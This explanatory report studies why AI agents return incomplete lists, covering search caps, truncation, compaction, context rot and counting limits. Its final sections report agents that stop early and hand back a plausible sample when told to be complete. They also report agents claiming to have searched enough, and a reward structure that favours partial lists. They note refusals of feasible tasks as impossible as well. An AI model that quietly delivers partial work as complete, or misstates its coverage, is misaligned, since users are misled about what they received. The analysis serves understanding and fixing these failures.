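Many search tools rank the records that match a query and return the best k, where k is a fixed number such as 5 or 10. This suits a question with one answer, but it limits recall in an aggregation task. If n items qualify and each is in a different record, the recall of one search is at most k/n. With k = 10, a search could return at most 10 of the 120 bridges in the earlier example, or about 8%.

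Choosing a larger k requires a rough idea of n, which is often what the user wants to know. Setting a very high k for every query would fill the context window with irrelevant text.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, express the complete answer as a union. If M chunks make up a collection of documents, then:

complete answer = items in chunk 1 ∪ items in chunk 2 ∪ … ∪ items in chunk M

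A top-k search keeps only k chunks, and no later step can recover items that appear only in the others. Ranking can leave out relevant chunks when their wording doesn't resemble the question. When Zhu and colleagues asked how many papers apply to the legal domain, a standard top-k system missed one paper because its wording differed too much from the question's.

Zhu and colleagues tested several systems on a set of research papers mixed with thousands of chunks of unrelated text. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the standard system retrieved 0.8% of the chunks with relevant evidence, and the best existing system retrieved 9.2%. Their own system, which filters the whole collection in several rounds and can bring back chunks it has discarded, retrieved 21% with the same model and 49% with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Yet the standard system's counts were more accurate, with a median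 error of 45% against 67% for the new system, so a plausible total doesn't prove that a system found the items.

In *Limits and exhaustive retrieval best practices*, Glean, a company that sells workplace search and agents, recommends ranked search for finding the most relevant documents and a direct query to the source system for exhaustive lists, such as every open ticket in a project. Even a direct query can return a truncated result when many records match.

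An agent can get around a cap on search results by running several narrower searches, but only if it detects that it has hit the cap. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks in a simulated workplace with 300 calendar events and 500 emails. Many of the search tools return at most five results, and their descriptions give this limit. In one failure, a search returned five calendar events, and the model answered as if they were the complete set. Getting exactly five results should have been a warning that the search may well have left some out, and the model could have searched again with a shorter date range.

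Styles and Miller note that the cap still occasionally causes errors in the strongest models, but don't report how often. These errors can't be very common in the best of them, because Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks in June 2026. However, the tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

The cap made some tasks impossible. To assign work to the person with the fewest tasks, an agent needs to count everyone's tasks, but the task search returned at most five results and no tool listed the people. Styles and Miller raised the cap on that search to 200.

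### One record and a count of the rest

An agent may overlook a limit that appears only in a tool's description. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sign in the search result itself works better. Their tasks don't ask for lists. In one, a user tells the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. Two reservations have that name and a cancellation can't be undone, so the agent should ask which one the user means. If it cancels one without asking, it has either missed the other or disregarded it.

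The researchers varied what the search returned and ran 16 such tasks on 36 earlier models and, in October 2026, on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra:

| What the search returned | Earlier models acted | Three newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with the limit in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
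| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

For the earlier models, a count was much less effective than a full listing. Most of them could report the count correctly when the researchers asked for it separately, so they hadn't simply failed to read it. But they opened the second record in only 30% of the runs with a count. They acted in 8% of the runs in which they opened it, compared with 74% of the runs in which they didn't.

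The newest models opened the second record every time a count showed that it existed. With no sign of another record, they acted almost as if there were only one. The description of the limit helped them less than the note did, which fits the WorkBench failure.

An agent would make the same mistake in a listing task if it received 20 records and a reported total of 600, then answered with only the 20. The newest models might avoid this, but the experiment can't show whether they would keep going, because fetching one more record takes a single call, while the other 580 could take dozens.

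Real tools often cap their results without indicating that more records exist. Zhao and colleagues used a Gemini model to examine the source code of 418 lookup tools, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Of the tools for MCP and similar toolkits that cap their results, 85 (about 40%) gave no count, flag or notice that more records existed. The researchers selected the tools by hand, so the share may be different for tools in general.

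In 73 of the 85 cases, the underlying service supplied the information, but the tool's code dropped it. For example, the payment company Stripe returns a "has_more" flag with a list of customers, but its tool for agents omits the flag. MCP has no standard field for marking a tool result as partial, so each tool's developer has to add a marker.

### Pages the agent never requests

If a source uses pagination, the first page often comes with a flag or a cursor, a marker that the agent sends back to get the next page. Either one can indicate that the data are incomplete, but the agent still has to request the rest.

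Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from their own software, which connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor to issue trackers and other services. Results often exceeded the 8,000-token budget, and for one kind of project record 37% did. Yet no agent in the logs requested a second portion of a result.

Petrova and colleagues couldn't confirm this with data from other products. A coding agent often needs just one file or ticket, so it may have good reason to stop once it finds a likely candidate. The newest models in Zhao and colleagues' tests did make the extra call, so agents can paginate, but a tool's developer shouldn't assume that they will.

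An agent that tries to read every page may run out of tool calls. Glean's *Agent execution limits* describes a hard cap on tool calls per run and advises against designs that need one call per record. Glean also stops scheduled runs after about 30 minutes, "without a clear application error".

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found similar losses in their own agent, which searches records of system activity for the causes of computer faults, dividing the work among several workers. In one set of 554 workers, 51% stopped at exactly their step limit. Workers could also choose whether to report their findings, and 98 passed on nothing. The part of the agent that wrote the conclusion could not distinguish this from finding nothing.

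### Results that the harness cuts

In a separate set of 720 runs, Sehgal and colleagues' harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third. It kept a fixed number of characters from the start of each result and discarded the rest, even though the largest prompt took up less than 6% of a 400,000-token window.

Whether an item reached the model depended on its position in the results, which contained several lists, always in the same order. In the truncated results, one list reached the model 99.3% of the time and another 4.7%. With data from a real deployment, the harness's 6,000-character limit let through 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second. A model could notice that the cut had left the text in an invalid format, but couldn't work out from it how many records were missing.

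Truncation did less harm in a controlled experiment. The agent identified the cause of the fault in all 15 runs with truncation and in 14 of 15 without it, but needed 28% more tool calls with truncation. The faulty process was very active and also appeared in other results, so the agent could still find it. If truncation removes the only record of a bridge or processor, the agent can't find that item in other results and may leave it off the final list.

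Sehgal and colleagues also examined seven software frameworks for building agents. One, langchain-core, contains code that keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, enough for two or three list entries of 50 tokens each. Another, smolagents, removes the middle of any output longer than 20,000 characters. Three frameworks don't truncate tool output, so more text has to fit in the context window.

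Other harnesses make the loss obvious. Claude Code by default warns about MCP tool results above 10,000 tokens and rejects those above 25,000, according to NUILab's *Claude Code token & thinking limits*. Xpoz's *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code* reproduces the error for a result of 25,013 tokens. The message gives the result's size and the limit, and recommends pagination, filters or a lower limit on results. The agent loses the entire result because of 13 extra tokens, but the message makes clear that data are missing and how to get them. ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management* describes a gentler method, which is to truncate the result and put its original size at the top.

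*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) notes that many harnesses now save long results to a file and give the model a pointer or a short preview. This works only if the agent can read the file. In Cursor, the built-in file-reading tool couldn't handle results over 100,000 characters, which made them "a dead end", according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *MCP file-read tool endlessly chains temp files for large outputs*.

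### Calls that exceed the context window

If the harness passes on more text than the window can hold, the whole call fails, as it did in the AMD case. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists of invented facts about drugs and asked for individual values. With 7,000 facts, or about 195,000 tokens, the model answered every question correctly. With 8,000, the prompt exceeded the 200,000-token limit and the API rejected it. Between those two sizes, accuracy fell from 100% to zero within about 200 facts.

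When a call is rejected for being too long, the error goes to the harness and the model never receives the input. The model gets information about the failure only if the harness includes it in a later, shorter call. If the harness instead removes text until the call fits and retries, the model's input may contain no sign that anything is missing.

Broad searches can far exceed the context limit. In GitHub's *Agent repeatedly runs broad searches causing massive context overflow* (2026), a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, describes a search for "Gmail" that found 5,006 matches. The resulting message had 41.7 million tokens, 46 times the space left in the window. The program warned that the message "might exceed" the limit, but the user couldn't tell whether it had been sent. Cutting the message to fit would have removed about 98% of it.

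In Glean's chat product, a conversation that grows too large stops working, and retrying doesn't help. Glean advises users to ask the agent for a summary, if it still responds, and paste that summary into a new chat. This gets the user past the limit, but the summary may leave out some items.

### History that the harness deletes or summarizes

Compaction can remove items that the model has already read and correctly identified. *You don't need long context* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that records coin tosses in a summary with a fixed maximum length. A summary of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b histories, but n tosses have 2^n possible sequences, so once n exceeds b, some sequences must share a summary and the agent can no longer recover every result.

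*KVMem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to any history. If two histories produce the same summary, the model can't use that summary to answer a question about how they differ. For instance, an agent that has found 119 bridges and one that has found 120 might both be left with only "more than a hundred bridges found so far", and neither could write out its list from that.

Zahn and Chana tested how many facts survive compression. They had Claude compress 2,000 facts, about 111,000 characters, into roughly 3,000 characters, and then asked it about 20 of them. It answered eight correctly (40%) and said it didn't have the information for the other 12. That 40% is almost certainly too high for the full set, because the facts averaged about 55 characters and a 3,000-character summary has room for only about 54 facts of that length, or less than 3%. The sample of 20 was probably too small or unrepresentative.

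Their second test supports this. After 20-fold compression, four models answered between 0% and 5% of the questions correctly. Even with summaries half as long as the original, scores ranged from 0% to 80%, so the results depend heavily on how a model summarizes.

In the first test, Claude could recognize that a fact was lost because the question named it. A request to list every item doesn't name the items, so it wouldn't show the model which ones are missing.

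Repeated compaction increases the loss. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces the prompt that the agent OpenClaw uses to update an earlier summary. The prompt instructs the model to "prune stale, duplicate, or superseded details". In a list of similar records, a model might mistake a separate item for a duplicate, though the instruction seems reasonable for a long conversation.

Compaction can also erase the user's instructions. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project requirements in a long conversation and summarized it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the requirements remained after the first round, 62% after the second and 46% after the third, and the model's output showed no sign of uncertainty. An instruction to include every item could be lost in the same way if the harness summarizes it with the rest of the conversation.

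If the harness clears old tool results instead, it may leave a placeholder, so the model can at least see that a result was there. The agent has to run the tool again to recover any items it hadn't written down.

### Lists that hit the output limit

The items that remain must still fit in the reply. Lists of short entries rarely reach the largest output limits, but developers can set lower ones. At 50 tokens per entry, a limit of 12,500 tokens would cut a list off after 250 entries.

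The output can't include a warning about this cut, because the cut happens after the last token the model writes. The list looks complete if the harness ignores the API's stop code and the text happens to end between two entries.

### How small losses add up

Suppose 600 records match a request, each appears in only one place, and an agent loses some of them at five points:

| Step | Items left | Share kept | Sign the model might receive |
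|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns at most 500 | 500 | 83% | A total of 600, or nothing |
| The agent reads four of five pages | 400 | 80% | A flag or cursor for the fifth page |
| The harness cuts a tenth of each page | 360 | 90% | A notice, damaged text, or nothing |
| Compaction loses a quarter of the items | 270 | 75% | A summary with no visible gaps |
| The output limit ends the list | 250 | 93% | Nothing |

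The final list has 250 of the 600 items, a recall of 42%, although no step lost more than a quarter of the items that reached it. Recall is the product of the shares kept at each step, so five steps that each kept 84% would give the same result. To reach 95% recall, each step would have to keep about 99%.

The list also looks more complete when it is compared with the output of a later step. It contains 250 of the 270 items left in the agent's notes after compaction, or 93%. Measuring the full loss requires the original search's total of 600, which many tools don't supply.

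Fixing the largest loss may not help. If compaction preserved all 360 items, the output limit would still stop the list at 250. Without that limit, preserving all 360 would raise recall to 60%.

The example overstates the loss when sources overlap. An item the agent misses on one page may turn up on another, just as Sehgal and colleagues' agent found the faulty process despite the missing text.

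## Do models miss items even when everything fits in the window?

A model's list may be incomplete even when the harness gives it all the material, well within its context window. This can happen because of context rot, the decline in accuracy as the input grows.

Context rot affects some tasks far more than others. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) tested GPT-5.4, which has a one-million-token window, on two benchmarks at increasing text lengths. RULER mostly requires finding facts planted in a long text. The synthetic part of OOLONG, the aggregation benchmark by Bertsch and colleagues, requires identifying totals and patterns across the whole text.

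| Length of the text (tokens) | RULER | OOLONG, synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.4% | 71.8% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 66.6% |
| 40,000 | 95.4% | 60.0% |
| 80,000 | 95.4% | 53.9% |
| 160,000 | 92.9% | 55.6% |
| 320,000 | 95.4% | 47.9% |

The model found planted facts as reliably in the longest texts as in the shortest, but its aggregation score fell by a third. Sandlund asked only 30 OOLONG questions at each length, so the score changes from one length to the next are unreliable. Bertsch and colleagues, who asked 400, found the same downward trend in other models.

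The longest texts in the table are slightly longer than the input that stopped InfoSeeker in the AMD case. GPT-5.4 can accept an input of that size without an error, but its score below 50% gives little reason to expect a complete table.

### Why aggregation suffers more

In an aggregation task, the model has to recognize and classify every relevant item and add it to a list or total, so one mistake can change the answer. It also has to rule out all the other passages, which a search for a single fact doesn't require.

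Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, tested whether models do worse when they must also rule out other matches. They gave models lists of random words, about 128,000 tokens long, in which exactly one run of five consecutive words met a set of conditions. They asked some models for any such run and then for all such runs. The correct answer to both questions was the same, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 93% to 59%, and from 91% to 20% with less reasoning. GPT-5.4's accuracy only fell from 95% to 93%.

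Near-misses lowered scores much more. When the researchers altered a quarter of the words so that each met one of the five conditions, no model scored above 7%. Many real lists have near-misses too, such as bridges from 1959 or 1970 in a search for bridges from the 1960s.

The number of things to check also matters, even if the number of tokens stays the same. In a related task, GPT-5.4 had to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. It succeeded 92% of the time when the 128,000-token input contained about 26,000 words, but 10% of the time when the words were shorter and the same number of tokens held 60,000. A long table of short entries may therefore be harder than a few long articles with the same number of tokens.

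These puzzles are artificial, and none has more than one correct run, so they don't show how many items a model would omit from a long list. In most of the tests, the models could also write only 16,000 tokens, and reaching that limit was the main cause of failure. A higher limit helped GPT-5.4, but it never did as well on the harder versions as on the basic one.

### The OOLONG results

Bertsch and colleagues built the synthetic OOLONG tasks from ten collections of short texts that are easy to classify, such as text messages that are either spam or not. Each text has a date and a user ID. Some questions are about how common a category is, others are about particular users, and the hardest are about how the categories changed over time. The researchers removed any text that two weaker models both misclassified, so that errors would come mainly from combining the classifications.

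As a check, four models repeated the tasks with the correct category written next to each text. Their scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the relevant texts and adding them up.

The other part of OOLONG uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans had recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, which gave the researchers reference answers. A typical question asks for the total number of rolls in an episode. An episode is about 55,000 tokens long. Its events are scattered through conversation, with tangents and repeated mentions, instead of being in separate records.

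| Model | Synthetic, 8K tokens | Synthetic, 128K | Transcripts, 55K | Transcripts, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 46.4% | 58.7% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 48.0% | 50.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 25.1% | 60.0% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 23.1% | 45.7% | 25.4% |

Only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 50% on the synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens. All the models in this table date from 2025.

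OOLONG scores are closer to strict success than to recall, so a score of 46% doesn't mean that the model missed more than half the items. For questions with a numerical answer, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so a count that is off by one scores 75%. If 100 texts qualify and a model finds 90 of them, its recall is 90% but its score is about 6%.

Some of the decline also comes from questions the models never answered. On synthetic inputs of 256,000 tokens, which filled only a quarter of its window, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit while still reasoning and returned nothing in 64% of cases. GPT-5.2 often called the task impossible or intractable. It attempted 32% of the questions at that length and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. A refusal lowers the score as much as a badly wrong count, but it can't mislead a user into thinking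 a list is complete.

### Counting records

Counting is a simple form of aggregation, since the model only has to find each item and add one. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered 1 to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked 12 groups of open-weight models to count the records. Each group could answer directly or after writing out its reasoning.

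Without reasoning, the models failed even on short passages as the number of records grew. At 1,000 tokens, median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, but accuracy still fell as the passages got longer. With reasoning, Ministral 3-8B's accuracy at counting five records dropped from 97% at 1,000 tokens to 70% at 20,000, and Nemotron v2-9B's dropped from 100% to 33%.

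The researchers explain this with the kind of calculation used in the concert example. If a model misses each of N records independently with probability γ, its chance of a correct count is (1 − γ)^N, and a longer passage increases γ. By this formula, Ministral's results imply a failure rate of about 0.7% per record at 1,000 tokens and 7% at 20,000. At the higher rate, it would count 20 records correctly only about 24% of the time.

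Shan and colleagues also examined how two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, count records. A model's attention determines how much each earlier part of the text influences the next token. Without reasoning, these models spread their attention over all the records at once, which gives an imprecise signal of how many there are. When they reason, they typically list the records one by one, focusing their attention on the next record at each step.

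The final count then depends almost entirely on that written list. When the researchers erased the models' internal representations of the original records after the list was complete, accuracy didn't change. When they erased the representations of the list instead, accuracy fell from 97% to 1% in Qwen and from 70% to 15% in Gemma. A record the model skips while listing is therefore unlikely to be counted.

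Writing a list helps only if the model can tell the items apart. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items, such as a long row of the letter "a" separated by commas. The estimated length up to which a model usually gives the exact count had a median of 50 items and a maximum of 627, with Claude Fable 5 at 317. Beyond its limit, a model typically fails abruptly, and its wrong answers are often round numbers or differ from the true count by exactly 100.

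Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median gain from reasoning was zero, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. A note such as "50 so far" helps little if nothing in the text marks where the fiftieth item was. Text without such markers is an extreme case, since bridges and processors have names, but a log with hundreds of nearly identical entries comes close to it.

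The median model began to miscount after 0.045% of its context window, so window size is a poor guide to how many items a model can track. From the earliest to the latest models in the study, the median window grew about 80-fold, while the median counting limit grew 1.6-fold.

### LOCA-bench: the same task with more data

The tests described so far give the model all the text at once. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) has agents collect it with tools, as they would in practice. Its 15 tasks use simulated versions of services like email, calendars, databases and an online shop. One task is to compile a schedule of final exams from a course website and emails. The researchers increase the amount of data, for example by adding courses, announcements and irrelevant messages, while keeping the instructions the same.

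The size of each version is the number of tokens in all the tool results an agent would need to read. The seven sizes range from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. At each size, every task has five variants, which gives 75 runs per model. A script marks each run as a pass or a fail by checking the final state of the files and databases.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
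| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 45.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Overflow explains part of this decline. If a run exceeded the model's window, the harness kept only the most recent text. The largest version doesn't fit in Claude Opus 4.5's window. Even with 128,000 tokens of data, the model's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, partly because it had to call tools again to recover text the harness had dropped.

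The other two proprietary models had much more room. At the same size, GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 tokens in a 400,000-token window, and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 101,000 in a window of more than a million. Yet compared with the smallest version, GPT-5.2's success rate had fallen by almost half and Gemini 3 Flash's by two thirds. A larger window prevents the overflow error and the truncation that goes with it, but it can't guarantee that the agent reads all the data or uses everything it has read.

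Gemini 3 Flash's average run had fewer tokens than the data it was supposed to read. The two counts may come from different tokenizers, but the comparison suggests that the agent often left some of the data unread. The number of tool calls also suggests incomplete reading. For most models, run length and the number of calls grew with the data up to about 96,000 tokens and then levelled off, although the largest version has more than two and a half times that much data. Models that retrieved more text tended to succeed more often.

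In one run, an agent had to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria and save them to a file. It requested the first page of 100 products, found none that qualified, and concluded that the shop had none. The shop had more than 200 products, and the agent could have requested the next page. Instead, it left the file empty and failed the task.

Zeng and colleagues think this happened because the tool result was so long that the model treated it as the whole catalogue. The run alone can't confirm that. In a shop with fewer than 100 products, a single page would have held everything, so an agent that never requests a second page could pass a small version of the task and fail a large one without any context rot. More data also means more items to process and more chances for error. The benchmark keeps the instructions fixed but not the amount of work, so its curve measures the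 combined effect of longer input and more work.

Other failures look more like context rot. One agent compiled an incomplete exam schedule because it used the course announcements but ignored the exams mentioned in emails. Another correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. A third changed the column names in a file after being told to keep them. Zeng and colleagues don't report how common each type of failure was. They also tested ways of managing the context, and several improved the results.

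### Do newer models still have the problem?

Newer models are considerably better at long inputs. In a test called MRCR v2, the model receives a long conversation containing eight similar pieces of writing and has to reproduce a particular one, such as the third poem on a topic. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

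This shows that GPT-6 Astra can find the right passage among similar ones almost anywhere in its window, but not that it can collect every relevant passage. Bertsch and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 also did very well on MRCR but scored far below GPT-5 on their synthetic tasks because it refused so many of them. OpenAI's published long-context results for GPT-6 Astra include no aggregation test.

LOCA-bench scores have risen sharply too. With 256,000 tokens of data, MiniMax M2.1 completed 5.3% of the tasks in the original study. The later MiniMax M3 completed 49.3% with the same kind of simple agent loop, according to *Context as an Environment* (2026). That paper's own system, which uses Qwen3.8-Max and manages the context with code, reached 86.7%, slightly below its 89.3% at 128,000 tokens. But *Beyond Memory* (2026) tested agents based on three models and found that success still generally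 fell as the data grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, though success with one of its methods stayed roughly steady above 96,000.

The evidence for progress is weaker on aggregation within a single input. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 synthetic OOLONG questions at 128,000 tokens, and it scored 64%. That is about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 62.4%, although with so few questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's true score could be more than ten points higher or lower.

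Pham and colleagues also created a task that closely resembles a real listing request. The model receives about 120,000 tokens of documents on 160 people and has to name everyone who meets three to five conditions. Exactly five people qualify, but many others meet all but one of the conditions. The evidence for each person is spread over several documents and often worded indirectly. For example, a fondness for watermelon shows that someone enjoys fruit, but owning a watermelon-scented candle doesn't.

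GPT-5.6 Sol named exactly the right five people 58% of the time when it read the documents directly. If all its errors were independent omissions, it would have about a 90% chance of finding each person. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 12% of the time, and GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 never did. The documents fit in the window and the answer is only five names long, so neither context overflow nor the output limit explains these results.

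Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests how well models combine information from long, fragmented medical records for insurance and healthcare cases. It scores completeness separately from accuracy, which requires that no claim contradict the record. In the late 2026 standings, GPT-6.2 Sol has the highest accuracy, at 98.9%, but the highest completeness is only 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A response passes if it is both complete and accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7% each. GPT-6.2 Sol's pass rate can't be higher than 41.7%, and almost none of its responses contradicted the record, so at most about 43% of them were complete. The published scores don't compare short records with long ones, so they don't show how many omissions are due to context rot. Some may instead reflect a different judgement about which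 details mattered.

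## Why does an agent stop at a sample when told to be complete?

Search caps, truncation and context rot can remove items without any decision by the agent. Sometimes, though, an agent told to list everything simply stops and returns a sample. There are five main explanations:

- The remaining data don't fit in the context window.
- The agent wrongly concludes that it has found everything.
- The agent concludes that further searching isn't worth the effort.
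- Other instructions, such as to keep to a format, ask no questions and never refuse, make a sample the easiest way to comply.
- Training has rewarded the model for plausible partial answers.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same run. The AMD run had an overflow error, and its prompts also favored a partial answer over a refusal. Training could also underlie the second and third explanations, because it affects how readily a model treats a search as finished.

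### Stopping with room to spare

Lack of space can't explain many of the incomplete tables in WideSearch, because the agents opened so few pages. Even o3, which opened the most, had room for about 20 more pages of the length assumed in the bridge example, with 38,000 tokens set aside for instructions, reasoning and the table. It probably had more room still, because the page-opening tool returned a summary of the relevant information instead of the full text.

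The context window might still have become a problem later, since human annotators consulted 44 pages on average, which would take 220,000 tokens in full. The agents stopped long before that point.

Wong and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that agents tended to give up on a search after one failed attempt, then answer from incomplete results or from memory. Other agents never split the request into searches that together covered all of it. The researchers don't report how common either failure was.

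Extra searches don't necessarily fix this. With reasoning turned on, Doubao-Seed-1.6 ran almost three times as many searches, but its item recall didn't improve.

### "Not found yet" and "does not exist"

When an agent searches for another bridge and finds none, it can't tell from the result whether it has already found every bridge or used the wrong search terms.

*SciExplore* (2026), a test of scientific research agents, includes a task to find mutations in the gene RNLS that are associated with amyloid deposits in the brain. The agent ran a reasonable keyword search, saw no direct match on the first page of results, and concluded that there was no evidence of such mutations. It could have looked up the condition in a catalogue of genetic associations and then checked for the gene.

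A small calculation shows how little one empty search proves. Suppose there is an even chance that one more bridge exists, and that a search would find it 20% of the time if it does. After n empty searches, the chance that the bridge exists is:

0.5 × 0.8^n ÷ (0.5 × 0.8^n + 0.5)

The chance is 44% after one empty search, 25% after five and 10% after ten. The formula assumes that the searches are independent. If the first one failed because the source uses the bridge's local name, four rewordings in English will fail for the same reason, and the chance stays at 44%. A real agent also doesn't know either starting probability.

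Empty searches are common even when there is more to find. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on 830 questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had marked the relevant documents for each question, and between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches found no new ones. Kimi K2.6 typically made two or three productive searches per question, but the last of them came around the ninth search. An agent that stopped after its first few empty searches would often have missed relevant documents.

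Searching for too long can also cause errors. Gupta and colleagues describe agents that find every correct item and then keep adding, such as by listing all eight planets and then Pluto. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes "premature handoff", in which an agent stops before it has gathered enough evidence or tried a reasonable fix, from "over-persistence", in which it continues after the evidence shows that it needs outside help.

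To tell the two apart, the study specifies for each task which observations and checks an agent must make before it has good reason to stop. The number of steps isn't enough to distinguish them, since an agent that quits at the first error and one that uses all 80 steps both fail the task. For a listing task, the equivalent would be a record of the sources an agent must read before it can know its list is complete.

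### How often do agents stop early?

The most direct figures come from *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model built for research agents, on 403 questions from four benchmarks. Both models had the same harness and the same two tools, one to search and one to open pages.

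The researchers first read a sample of the runs to identify the error categories, and GPT-5 then classified all the runs. Besides stopping too early, a model could overlook evidence it had retrieved, rely on search excerpts without opening the pages, follow irrelevant leads or write poor queries.

| Benchmark | Early stops, GPT-5-mini | Early stops, MiroThinker-30B | Accuracy, GPT-5-mini | Accuracy, MiroThinker-30B |
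|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 15% | 17% |
| BrowseComp-zh (Chinese) | 38 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 29% | 42% |
| GAIA (text only) | 41 of 103 | 12 of 103 | 56% | 63% |
| XBench-DS | 75 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 41% | 73% |

GPT-5-mini stopped early in 43% of its runs and MiroThinker-30B in about 4%. Both had the same questions and tools, so the difference must come mostly from the models. On BrowseComp, though, MiroThinker-30B got only two more correct answers than GPT-5-mini, and its most common error was poor queries.

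Some runs that stopped early still reached the right answer. On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini answered 41 questions correctly. Only 19 runs had no errors, and six had errors but didn't stop early, so at least 16 of the correct answers must have come from the 75 runs that did. These benchmarks mostly ask for a single answer, so one good source can be enough. On a listing task, the sources an agent hadn't read could well contain more items. Yu and colleagues note that early stopping often appears in exhaustive searches and counting tasks, but they don't give separate figures for them.

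Other studies of single-answer questions found that early stopping was not the main problem. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined failed runs by eight agents and found that only 22.8% ended without the agent having retrieved the decisive evidence. In 25% of the failed runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text.

Agents that searched less missed more. The median number of tool calls in a failed run ranged from 5 to 75, depending on the agent. Missing evidence explained 29% to 33% of failures for the agents with the fewest calls, compared with 16% to 19% for those with the most. But more than half of the failures among the agents that searched most came from mishandling the candidates they had found or neglecting the question's conditions. Making an agent search longer may therefore replace some of its omissions with other mistakes.

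In Liu and Zhu's experiment, failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. Liu and Zhu think this is reasonable, because an agent that hasn't found the answer has reason to keep looking. One agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because the context window overflowed.

### Stopping at an acceptable answer

These results may differ from WideSearch's because an agent compiling a list can return a partial list after the first useful page, while an agent looking for one fact has nothing to return until it finds a candidate.

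*CAVEAT* (2026), an online-shopping test, supports this explanation. Agents must find the best product that meets a user's requirements in a shop designed to steer them towards others. In all 50 of its failures on the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best one. The count includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often the model stopped at page one overall.

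A partial list is similarly acceptable because every entry can be correct. This is an inference from different tasks and models. A direct test would give the same agent single-answer and listing questions about the same sources and compare when it stops on each.

*CAVEAT* can't determine whether the agents thought they had seen enough or just avoided the effort. Agents often stated that they had searched enough, but they did so in both successful and failed runs, so these statements are weak evidence of how much they had covered.

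### The rewards for a partial list

If a list has no wrong entries and contains a share r of the correct items, its F1 is 2r ÷ (1 + r). A refusal contains no items, so it scores zero.

| Share of the items found | F1 | Gain from the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None (refusal) | 0 | |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.14 |

An agent that returns half the list earns two thirds of the full score. The last quarter of the items adds only about a third as much to the score as the first quarter, and it often contains the obscure items that take the most work to find.

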